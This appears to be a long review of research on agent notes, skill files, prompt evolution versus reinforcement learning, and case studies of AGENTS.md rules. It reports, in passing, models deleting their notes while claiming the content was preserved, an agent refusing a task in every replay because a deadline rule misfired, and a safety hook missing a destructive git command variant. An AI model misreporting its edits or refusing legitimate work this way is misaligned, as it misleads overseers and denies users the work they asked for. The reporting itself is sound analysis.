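The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that makes 24 from four given numbers. Early in the series, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it in its notes, and used it for nearly every later puzzle. Here the saved program clearly caused the gain, because the same model with the same prompt and empty notes solved only 19%. Claude could have done the same, but it kept doing the arithmetic by hand and hardly improved.

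Scores on the maths exams rose from 6.7% to 40.6%, but the detailed prompt alone produced more than two-thirds of that gain, and pasting in old answers produced most of the rest. Curation added 1.5 points, or 2 of the 133 questions.

Suzgun and colleagues also checked whether extra computation could explain the gains. On the 30 questions of the 2024 exam, Claude scored 36.7% with the detailed prompt and empty notes. Taking the most common of three answers gave 33.3%, while the first version of the method, which updates the notes only after each answer, scored 50.0%. The comparison is reasonably fair, since three answers under the detailed prompt use about 1,500 tokens and Claude averaged 1,831 per question with notes. However, the method's lead over the three-answer vote is only five questions.

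Weaker models gained less, and sometimes scored worse. GPT-4o mini scored below its plain-prompt baseline on the 2024 exam with either version of the notes. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that a model which rarely finds correct solutions fills its notes with bad solutions, then applies those to similar questions. They also saw models delete old notes by replacing them with a remark that the previous content was preserved.

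### Small edits instead of rewrites

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found such a loss when they ran Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for email, files and similar work. After 60 updates, the notes held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model rewrote the notes as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. The researchers call this "context collapse". It is a single case, but any method that has a model rewrite its whole memory at each step runs the same risk.

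Their own method, ACE (short for the paper's title), never asks a model to rewrite the whole text. It keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. Three roles maintain it:

- The generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
- The reflector reads the record of the attempt and works out what went right or wrong.
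- The curator turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries.

Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook, so the model can't drop old text by accident. The code also removes near-duplicates by comparing embeddings. For example, a release playbook might have an entry with the instruction to check the changelog heading before pushing the tag, and correcting that entry later would leave the others unchanged.

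Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, so no stronger model could pass its knowledge to a weaker one. In one setting, ACE built the playbook on training tasks and was then tested on separate tasks. In the other, it worked through the test tasks in order and learned from each one only after attempting it. Both settings therefore measure performance on tasks that ACE hadn't yet learned from. Besides AppWorld, the table includes two finance tests. In FiNER, the model chooses from 139 labels for items in company filings, and in Formula, it does financial calculations.

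| Average score (%) | Correct answers available while learning? | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, learned from training tasks | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, learned from training tasks | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, learned during the test | Yes | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, learned during the test | No | 56.1 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
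| Dynamic Cheatsheet, learned during the test | No | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |

On AppWorld, the correct answers made little difference because the agent writes code to operate the apps and gets an error message when the code fails. FiNER gives no such feedback when a label is wrong. Without the correct answers, ACE gained almost nothing from the FiNER training tasks and lost 3.4 points when it learned during the test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unreliable feedback can fill the playbook with misleading entries.

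The paper's headline score for learning during the AppWorld test is 59.5%, but that run started with a playbook already developed from the training tasks. Without that preparation, the score is 56.1%, as shown in the table, and the lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet falls from 7.6 points to 4.2.

Extra computation explains little of the gain. With one pass over the training tasks and no separate reflector, ACE still scored 55.1% on AppWorld, keeping about three-quarters of the full improvement. GEPA, a rival method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on records of the agent's attempts, used four times as many attempts and reached only 46.4%. The amount of text doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since filling the prompt with as many worked examples from the training tasks as would fit gave 46.0%. The most likely cause is therefore the content of the playbook, together with the feedback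 that shaped it.

Zhang and colleagues argue from this that models do better with long, detailed notes than with summaries. The length needn't cost much. In their caching test with GPT-5.1, the provider reused 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. A playbook serves many tasks in the same set of apps, whereas a skill covers one type of task. This may explain why the advice seems to conflict with SkillsBench, where the tasks with the longest skills gained least. Zhang and colleagues also concede that some problems need only a single rule. For the Game of 24, one Python program was enough.

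### Where the feedback comes from

Feedback alone may not explain why ACE had gains where SkillsBench had losses. ACE also loads its whole playbook into the prompt, so the agent can't overlook it as the Codex and Gemini CLI solvers did. And each playbook served hundreds of related tasks, so a lesson from one had many chances to help with others.

*SkillLearnBench* (2026) more directly compares four ways to produce a skill: writing it once, revising it after the agent reviews its own attempts, revising it with a teacher's guidance, and following a structured skill-writing procedure. It applies each skill to several instances of the same task to test whether the skill can be reused. Repeated revision helped mainly when the feedback came from outside, and agents that relied on their own feedback didn't improve with more rounds. None of the methods produced skills as good as those written by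 people, and on open-ended tasks the learned skills could do harm.

A teacher's guidance, though, includes more than a verdict on the agent's work. If an expert explains which statistical distribution to use, the skill improves because the file now contains the expert's knowledge. This is a good way to make a skill, but it is closer to dictation than to an agent learning from its own experience.

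*CoEvoSkills* (2026) tries to get detailed feedback without a teacher. One model writes and revises the skill, while an independent verifier writes tests for the results. The skill's provisional score is the share of those tests that pass:

score = (number of the verifier's tests passed) / (total number of tests)

The writer can see which tests failed and gets up to 15 repair attempts. The method also checks the result against the task's real, hidden tests up to five times, but receives only a pass or fail. If the result passes the verifier's tests but fails the real ones, the verifier has to write harder tests.

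This design makes it important to control for computation, because extra attempts alone raise the chance of success. An agent that passes a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, even without a skill. A fair comparison would either give an agent without a skill the same number of checked attempts or test the finished skill on tasks that weren't used to write it.

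*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) compares agents that work through a stream of subtasks in sequence with agents that do each subtask independently. The difference in their results reflects what earlier work contributed to later work. The benchmark has five streams of 100 subtasks, and after each subtask the agent gets feedback and can create or edit skills.

*SkillClaw* (2026) revises a shared collection of skills using sessions from many users instead of one agent, with no person selecting the changes. Its developers report substantial improvements for the model qwen3-max in a simulation with several users. Pooling sessions should expose a skill to more kinds of failure than one user would meet. But a wrong lesson from one session could also reach everybody, so testing each edit matters more than it does for private notes.

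### Repairing a skill without breaking it

Learning from experience also requires an agent to edit a file without damaging the rest of it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillScriptBench* with 350 maintenance tasks on skills that contain scripts. For 150 tasks, they inserted faults into the scripts of 100 public skills. The other 200 tasks use 50 skills in four states each: no fault, a fault in the instructions, a fault in the scripts, and faults in both. The request is the same in all four states, so if it describes a symptom when the skill has no fault, the bug report is false and the agent should leave the skill alone.

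A revised skill passes only if it behaves correctly and the commands in its SKILL.md work with its scripts. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with three runs per task.

| State of the skill | Model edits only SKILL.md | Model edits everything | Everything, then a guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the instructions | 27.0 | 27.3 | 69.3 |
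| Fault in the scripts | 0.0 | 56.7 | 79.7 |
| Faults in both | 0.0 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| Public skills with script faults | 0.0 | 62.2 | 77.4 |
| No fault | 99.7 | 91.8 | 98.5 |

Models that could edit everything repaired more than half of the script faults, but they also broke working skills in about 8% of runs. They fixed faulty instructions barely more often than models that couldn't see the scripts. In about two-thirds of those cases, the scripts still worked after the revision but the documented usage remained wrong.

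The guided revision starts from a syntax tree, a parser's map of the code's structure. The model matches each requirement in the request to specific places in the code and lists the behaviour that is already correct. It may then edit only the places it has marked as faulty. Finally, it updates SKILL.md to match the scripts. Across all the faulty skills, this raised the success rate from 54.8% to 76.7%, a gain of 21.9 points (95% interval 17.2 to 26.3).

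In one stock-screening skill, for example, the script passed the wrong value to six settings. The ordinary revision left all six errors in place, while the guided revision corrected them. The uncorrected script ran without an error message but missed the price patterns it was supposed to find, so an agent that treats a clean exit as success would have concluded from this run that the skill worked.

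The guided revision makes extra model calls, so Liu and colleagues tested whether an extra round of editing without the syntax tree would work as well. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate across all four states was 63.7% after the ordinary revision, 69.2% after an extra round without structural information, and 84.8% with the full method. The extra round accounts for at most about a quarter of the gain. It also lowered the share of fault-free skills that still worked from 88.7% to 78.7%, while the full method, in which the model is told what to leave alone, raised it to 99.3%.

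The benchmark also includes an adapted version of CoEvoSkills, which repaired 48.8% of the faulty skills, fewer than the ordinary revision did. This result is weak evidence about the original method, because the adapted verifier examines the skill only once and can trigger only one revision. Its automatic checks cover only whether files and certain text are present and whether the syntax is valid. The stock screener would have passed these checks because its six wrong values are all valid code.

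Even with guidance, reliability is modest. Liu and colleagues counted how often a model handled all four states of the same skill correctly in all three runs. Models did so in 17 of 200 combinations of skill and model with ordinary revision, and in 67 with guided revision. The task was also easier than learning from experience, because the agents were given a written maintenance request. An agent that revises its own skills must first notice and diagnose the problem.

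## Written files compared with training the model

A developer can train the model on a lesson instead of writing it in a file. Training changes the model's weights, so the agent doesn't need to open a file. Training brings larger gains when there are thousands of problems with answers that a program can check. But improving text costs far less, and in one direct comparison it also gave better results. In 2026 one team trained a small model with skill files, then removed the files without lowering the model's scores. Nobody has shown that either method lets an agent learn a job over months the way an employee does.

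### What the case for files assumes

The case for files depends on three assumptions: people or agents can put useful procedures into words, the agent will find and follow the instructions, and text is easier than weights to check, undo and move to another model.

The release procedure for the JavaScript library is easy to write down because every step is a command or a rule. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that much other work is harder to put into words. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next, who must play from the notes alone. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel thinks anyone who teaches a language model by editing its prompt is in the same position as this teacher. His own tools for tidying transcripts and choosing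 clips never got beyond "5/10", while his human editors kept improving because they noticed many small things for themselves. When he rewrote a bad paragraph, the models' next suggestions were better, but the improvement was gone by the end of the session, and he doubted that a written summary could preserve it.

The analogy is unfair in one respect, because the student can't play at all, while a model that opens a skill can usually do most of the work already. The model is more like a trained saxophonist reading a band's notes on how it plays a song. That existing ability is probably why naming the right statistical distribution helped so much on SkillsBench's flood task. Choosing a good clip depends more on taste, which is much harder to write down, so Patel's objection seems right for that task. He also expected written summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, which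 already consists largely of text.

Written files help only if agents find and follow them, and agents don't do this reliably. In the test by Han, Xu and colleagues, agents opened the relevant skill in only 32% to 97% of runs. *SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.35 million records of real agent sessions and found that in only 3.2% did a skill load successfully and the agent then take a further action. Many of the other sessions probably needed no skill, so this figure doesn't show how often skills fail. By contrast, a procedure in the model's weights doesn't need to be opened and takes up no space in the context window.

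The clearest advantage of text is that it is easier to check and undo. Jiang and colleagues compare a skill that people have verified in several settings to a tested library function, which is more reliable than code written on the spot. A team can delete one wrong line from AGENTS.md, but it has no comparable way to find and remove one lesson from a model's weights. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a research keynote, points out that many methods of evaluating and aligning models assume a single fixed model. If an agent's weights kept changing, the results of last month's safety test might no longer apply.

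Text can also move between models. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, developed prompts with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and gave them unchanged to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average score on six tests rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Half of the 9.0-point gain came from one test, so the prompts didn't transfer equally well to all six.

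But people can read a text and still fail to predict its effect on a model. Agrawal and colleagues also searched for additions to a prompt that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. With one resulting prompt, which included facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a maths exam fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. A reviewer might call those facts pointless but probably wouldn't expect them to lower the score so much.

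### Evolved prompts and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes several attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

advantage of attempt *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

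If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, and two of five attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each pass has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. These advantages determine which attempts the algorithm encourages, but they contain no information about why an attempt failed.

In GEPA, a model reads records that explain a failure, such as error messages, then diagnoses the problem and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same few tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set. It continues to develop any prompt that is the best on at least one validation task, which keeps the search from getting stuck on a single approach.

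Agrawal and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 8B. GRPO made 24,000 attempts for each test. Scores are in percent.

| Test | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating requests while protecting privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
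| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 maths exam | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tests. The paper's claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from one test and counts only the attempts GEPA made before it found its best prompt. GEPA's full budgets of attempts were 3 to 13 times smaller than GRPO's.

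Part of GEPA's lead comes from the weak starting prompts. For the second search in HotpotQA, the original prompt did little more than name the inputs and the output. GEPA's version adds an explanation that this search should find what the first one missed, along with examples. A competent developer would have written some of that at the start. GRPO also gained only one point on HotpotQA from 24,000 attempts, which may be far below what training can achieve. On the AIME exam, where a missing instruction is a less likely cause of failure, GRPO gained 10.7 points and GEPA 4.7. That fits the idea that training is better at developing abilities that are hard to put into words, but the exam has only 30 problems.

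### Storing the lessons of training as text

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps GRPO's groups of attempts but replaces the numerical advantage with a written lesson and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model summarises each attempt, compares the successes with the failures, and writes down what made the difference. It then adds, changes or deletes entries in a list of lessons, which goes into the prompt for later problems.

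They ran this on 100 maths problems, with three passes and five attempts per problem, then tested the lessons on two AIME exams with 32 runs per problem. All the models could run code. The last row shows ReTool, an earlier method that trains the weights with reinforcement learning.

| Model and method | Cost of learning | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
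| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671B), written lessons | $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, written lessons | $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReTool | $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |

Cai and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek with $18 of written lessons beats models that cost $10,000 or more to train. But it already beat them without the lessons, so the result mainly compares a very large model with smaller ones. The two 32B models allow a fairer comparison because they are the same size and started with similar scores. Training added 37.4 and 26.2 points, while written lessons added 4.4 and 5.9. The models and practice problems still differ, but a gap this wide suggests that training can build mathematical ability that a list of lessons can't.

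The benefit of the lessons depended on experience. When DeepSeek wrote the same number of lessons without attempting any problems, its scores fell slightly. When it learned from attempts without correct answers to check them against, its 2025 score rose by 1.0 point instead of 5.4.

Training a model for one task can make it worse at another, which the table doesn't show. On a web-search test, the maths-trained ReTool model scored 18.3%, compared with 31.9% for the same model before training. Written lessons avoid this because a developer can load one list for maths and another for web search, though a person or program still has to choose the right list.

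Training is cheaper in the long run only with heavy use. Cai and colleagues estimate that each problem costs about 2 cents with DeepSeek and its lessons, and half a cent with the trained 32B model on dedicated hardware that is kept busy. At those prices, the savings cover the extra $9,982 spent on training after about 665,000 problems, or 69 days of nonstop work at their estimated speed. A small team would rarely run that many problems.

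GEPA and Training-Free GRPO put the learned text directly into the prompt rather than testing skill folders, so the model never has to choose and open a SKILL.md. Their results are therefore evidence about what a model can learn from text, but not about whether an agent would find that text in a skill folder.

### Training a model until it can do without the files

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL0*, gave a model skill files during reinforcement learning and gradually took them away. For ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, training started with six files, continued with at most three, and ended with none. Every ten training steps, the software measured how much each group of skills still helped:

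helpfulness = accuracy with skills − accuracy without skills

It dropped any file that no longer helped and kept the most useful of the rest, up to the current limit.

The finished 3-billion-parameter model completed 87.9% of the tasks without the files and 86.3% with them. A similar system trained without skills reached 78.2%, which suggests that training with the files had a lasting benefit. Removing the files during training also helped. When all six stayed available throughout, the model's score fell by 12.3 points once it had to work without them.

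The larger, 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.8% on ALFWorld, about the same as SkillRL, a method that keeps its skills in the prompt, which scored 89.9%. On questions that require a search, the model scored 44.4% and SkillRL scored 47.1%, so removing the files can still reduce performance.

The clearest figures on tokens come from WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Lu and colleagues ran the same trained model with and without skills. The small model used about 940 tokens per step with skills and 490 without them. Its accuracy was slightly higher without skills, at 66.4% compared with 64.1%, a difference of three tasks out of 128. The paper's larger headline saving, from 2,210 tokens with SkillRL to 380 on ALFWorld, comes partly from converting the agent's text history into compact images, which is unrelated to learning skills.

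#### Which skills to train and which to keep

A developer could also take records of agents that used skills successfully, delete the skill text, and train a model to imitate what remains. But the remaining text may still refer to the skill. In an example from *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), an agent creates a script "according to the task guidance". If that phrase stays in the training data after the guidance is deleted, the model learns to cite instructions that aren't in its input.

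In SkillCore, Liu and colleagues therefore removed such remarks along with the skills, but only for general procedures such as debugging and code review. They left the calls in place for skills that depend on private information or a particular system, and included some of these examples in the training so that the model would still open a skill when it needed one.

| Model and training | Change in judged quality | Opens a needed task-specific skill | Still tries to open a general skill |
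|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | – | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, general procedures only | +54.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the mixed examples | +42.8% | 52.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, before | – | 65.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general procedures only | +16.0% | 7.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with the mixed examples | +7.3% | 65.8% | 30.2% |

Training only on general procedures nearly stopped the models from opening any skills, including those they needed. Adding the mixed examples made the models open skills again but reduced the gain in quality, and they tried to open general skills about as often as before training. The paper's abstract reports gains of 54.4% and 24.8% together with preserved skill use, but no single model achieved both. The gains come from models trained without the mixed examples, and the 24.8% gain also required twice as much data.

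The quality scores also need caution because Claude Opus 4.8 both selected the training examples and judged the results. The trained models may simply have learned to produce what it scores highly. Each test covered at most three rounds of work with recorded tool results and didn't check whether the agent could finish a real task. The small model also improved about as much on tasks whose skills were absent from its training data, so it may have learned generally good working habits rather than the contents of particular skills.

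*SkillScaffold* (2026) reports that success without skills rose by 16.6 to 65.0 points on four benchmarks during training, although one of these gains could be due to chance. The gains were measured on practice tasks where skills had helped early in training, so ordinary practice could account for part of the rise.

Liu and colleagues' division between general and specific skills still seems sensible. A debugging method is useful in thousands of projects and changes slowly, so a developer can reasonably train models on it. The steps in `release-library` depend on one team's publishing job. If the team changes that job, it can correct SKILL.md in a minute, while a model trained on the old steps would need more training or a file that overrides them.

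### Forecasts about learning on the job

Continual learning is a model's ability to keep learning from new experience after its initial training. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. One of the people behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028, arguing that AI systems will speed up AI research. Both dates are personal judgements, and no experiment measured progress towards either.

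Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed Patel's view that reinforcement learning differs in kind from human learning. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which training could imitate. He says current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but that both are differences of degree. The experiments support his claim that these weaknesses are real. DeepSeek's written lessons helped much less without correct answers, and GRPO needed thousands of attempts for modest gains, though these results can't show how soon the weaknesses will disappear.

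Others doubt that the lack of weight updates is the obstacle. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the kind of learning Patel describes doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that trained models learn and adapt very well within a context of a million tokens. That would help an agent whose whole job fits in its context, but an agent that starts a new session every day would benefit only if its files carried over the right lessons.

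Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, that laboratories wouldn't need to train models in skills such as using a browser or Excel if they were close to building a human-like learner. He forecast that laboratories would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay from May 2026, the researcher Andrew Lampinen also argued that people are still better at continual learning.

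Some companies are pursuing weight updates. The founders of Engram want to train what a team knows into a model until it has the company knowledge of an employee of several years, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls the loss of old abilities during new training "totally curable". Sutton and Engram's founders have a commercial interest in being right. They would have to solve the problem measured in the maths-trained model that got worse at web search, and an agent that learned from its work every day would face that problem with every update.

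## Case reports, surveys and observational studies

Experiments on instruction files last minutes or hours, but records from real projects can cover the months that a team may work with the same file. One developer's rules tripled in length within six weeks, and outdated documentation kept coming back. In a comparison of projects that began using coding agents, code complexity then rose about half as much in those that had committed files to configure their AI tools as in those that had not. But nobody assigned these files at random, so the projects with files may have done better for some other reason.

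### Six weeks of one developer's rules

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied a private repository that holds the author's job search, language study and personal deadlines. Three agent tools edited it daily from 4 September to 15 October 2026. All three loaded the same AGENTS.md at the start of each session and could open 11 skills.

The author's policy was to record every mistake an agent might repeat and to add a written rule or an automatic check. One check was a hook (a small program that the harness runs before each command) that blocked destructive commands. Another ran 17 tests on every commit for faults such as dead links and wrong counts, and rejected any commit that failed.

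The resulting ledger lists 118 failures. Outdated documentation accounts for 48 of them, wrong facts stated by an agent for 20, and destructive or risky actions for only 6. The count for outdated documentation depends heavily on how hard the author looked, because 35 of the 48 came from a single day when two audits covered the whole repository. Without that day, outdated documentation accounts for 13 of 83 failures.

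Of the 118 fixes, 39 were followed by another failure of the same kind, 8 were followed by none for at least a week, and 71 have an unknown outcome. These counts are a poor measure of how well written lessons work, because 57 of the fixes only corrected the faulty document and added no lesson. A recurrence was also counted when a check worked but a different sort of outdated statement appeared, which happened repeatedly. On 24 September the author added a check for files that must change together, on 3 October one for wrong counts of skills and scripts, and on 9 October one for the names of retired scripts. Each check stopped the pattern it covered, but something else was out of date within one to nine days.

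#### Where the rules went

AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. The author then added a check that capped its size, and it ended the study at 1,435 words. The rules mostly moved into skills and instruction files for single folders. Total rule text rose from 4,921 words to 17,366, fell to 11,877 when the author pruned it by hand, and had grown to 15,122 three weeks later. AGENTS.md, which is always loaded, fell from about 19% of the total to 9%, while the total tripled. The cap saved space in the context window, but the author had more text to maintain, and agents had to open the right skill to see much of it.

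This harness changes unusually often. In a sample of 441 company repositories described below, 73.8% of the AI configuration files never changed after their first commit.

#### False alarms and gaps

The checks themselves caused problems. The hook searched each command for forbidden text, so it blocked a harmless documentation edit that quoted a forbidden command, and it did so again weeks later. It also caught `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, but missed the same command with an extra option after `git`.

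Another fix did more damage. The author added a timer that fetched new changes in the background, to stop agents on the laptop from editing old copies. The timer kept running while agents were working, set their unsaved edits aside 197 times, and sometimes caused conflicts mid-session.

In session logs, the hook blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete folders and their contents, and all four attempts to overwrite the shared history by force. The counts don't show how many of the blocked commands would have done harm.

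### Replaying old failures without their fixes

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tested whether the fixes still mattered by giving an agent the original tasks from five past failures again. Each run used a copy of the repository, and only half of the copies included the fix. The table shows how many runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated the failure.

| Past failure | Type of fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
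|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old skill counts in the documentation | Check at commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Check at commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarding uncommitted notes | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined | Agent declined |

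The paper's title is based on three failures that no longer occurred, but only one of them tests a written rule. A ban on the dash was in AGENTS.md in both conditions, and no agent in the notes task tried the destructive command, so the hook was never needed. The remaining failure, which involved reversed decisions, did not occur in three runs without the rule about them. An agent that still made this mistake 30% of the time would avoid it in all three runs about a third of the time. The original failures also happened with other models, so a change of model could explain the result as easily as general progress.

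The result for skill counts, 3 of 3 against 0 of 2, is not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but it is more convincing because we can see how the check worked. It rejected the first commit and printed the lines that were wrong, and the agent corrected them. By contrast, the written rule about time estimates made no difference on the older Sonnet 4.5, where two of three estimates were far too high with or without it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a larger test, ContextCov, in which turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

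The declined task shows how a rule can have unintended effects. One skill told agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was near. The replays used an old copy of the repository but the computer's current date, so every deadline looked urgent and Sonnet 5.5 refused the task in all six runs.

A monthly audit by a language model was meant to catch outdated documentation that the checks missed. One audit with Sonnet 5.5 found about half of 47 known errors, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. The share of errors found may overstate the audit's ability to detect them, since an earlier model audit had already found 22 of the 47.

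One person designed the rules, wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures to replay and settled every disagreement about how to classify them. A second model labelled the incidents without seeing the first labels, which makes the categories more consistent, but the repository may still not be typical. Thirty replay sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so another team could easily check which of its own rules still have an effect.

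OpenAI reports a similar experience on a much larger project. *Harness engineering*, its February 2026 account of an internal product for which Codex wrote all the code, says that a single large AGENTS.md failed because it crowded out the task and went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documentation, and added automatic checks and a recurring agent task to find outdated pages. OpenAI sells Codex and had no comparison team, so the account describes what one company settled on but is weak evidence that the arrangement made the project succeed.

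### Why developers change their rules

*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 99 developers and on 7,310 rules from 83 open-source projects. The projects used code editors with built-in AI, such as Cursor and Windsurf.

Most of the developers (77.8%) said they change rules to correct the AI's errors, usually by adding a prohibition. This seems to differ from the project histories, where the most common reasons for changes were to impose new constraints as the project grew (29.2%) and to add background information (26.6%).

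Cai and colleagues could assign a clear reason to only 504 of 1,540 changes, using the commit message and the other files in the commit. A rule added along with a new folder is fairly easy to explain this way. But when an agent makes a mistake in a chat and the developer adds "never do this" to the rules, the commit may contain no sign of the mistake. Commit histories therefore probably undercount rules added to correct agents' mistakes.

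Developers also rated rules about architecture as highly important, but the files mostly contain rules about workflow and formatting. Architecture may be harder to describe in one line, or people may write rules in response to the most recent mistake that frustrated them.

The survey has a narrow base. It received only 99 usable responses to 2,140 delivered invitations (4.6%), and 43 of those responses came from China. People who care about rule files were presumably more likely to reply.

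### Code quality after agents arrive

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed data on 509 open-source projects that had begun to accept pull requests from coding agents. They separated projects that had committed any AI configuration by November 2025 from those that had not. Most of the configuration was instruction files, but skills, tool settings and definitions of specialised agents also counted.

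The method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much a project changed after its first agent pull request and subtracts the change over the same period in similar projects without agents. The main comparison covers projects where agents were the first AI tool.

| Change after agents arrived | No AI configuration (214 projects) | Some AI configuration (182 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity (how hard the code is to follow) | +52.7% | +26.7% |
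| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in the configured projects, even though they added more code. This difference matters for maintenance, but it is uncertain. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues show that complexity rose significantly in each group, but they don't test whether the two increases differ. A rough calculation from their standard errors gives p ≈ 0.18 for the difference in complexity and p ≈ 0.40 for the difference in warnings, though it treats the groups as independent when they share the same controls. When they include projects that already used other AI tools, the gap in complexity narrows to 54.4% against 35.9%, and the gap in warnings nearly disappears.

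The timing of the files also makes the results harder to interpret. In the main comparison, only 3.8% of the configured projects committed their first file before the month the agents arrived, and the rest did so during that month or later. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that some teams wrote files because agents had already damaged the code, which would hide part of the files' benefit. But teams that got good results from agents may also have been more likely to keep using and configuring them.

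#### How a well-run project could produce both

Observational studies can mistake the effect of a team's review habits for the effect of an AGENTS.md file. For example, two teams might maintain small JavaScript libraries, one reviewing every change and asking for long functions to be split up, the other merging anything that passes the tests. Both libraries stay tidy while only a few changes arrive each month. When agents start to send far more code, the first team keeps rejecting tangled functions, and the same care leads it to write an AGENTS.md. Its library then grows in complexity less than the other team's, but it would have done so even without the file.

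Difference-in-differences removes any fixed gap that existed between the teams beforehand, but not the effect of a habit that starts to matter only when the agents arrive. The configured projects were also more active, with a median of 389 pull requests compared with 87, and they may have used better models, which the data don't record. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call their findings "hypothesis-generating". The hypothesis is a good one, but the findings don't justify expecting a copied rules file to halve a team's complexity problem.

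### Merge rates before and after

In *Toward Instructions-as-Code*, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) compared the share of agent pull requests that maintainers merged before and after each project added its first instruction file. The study covered 15,549 agent pull requests in 148 projects. The merge rate rose by at least a fifth of its earlier value in 27.7% of projects and fell by at least a fifth in 26.4%.

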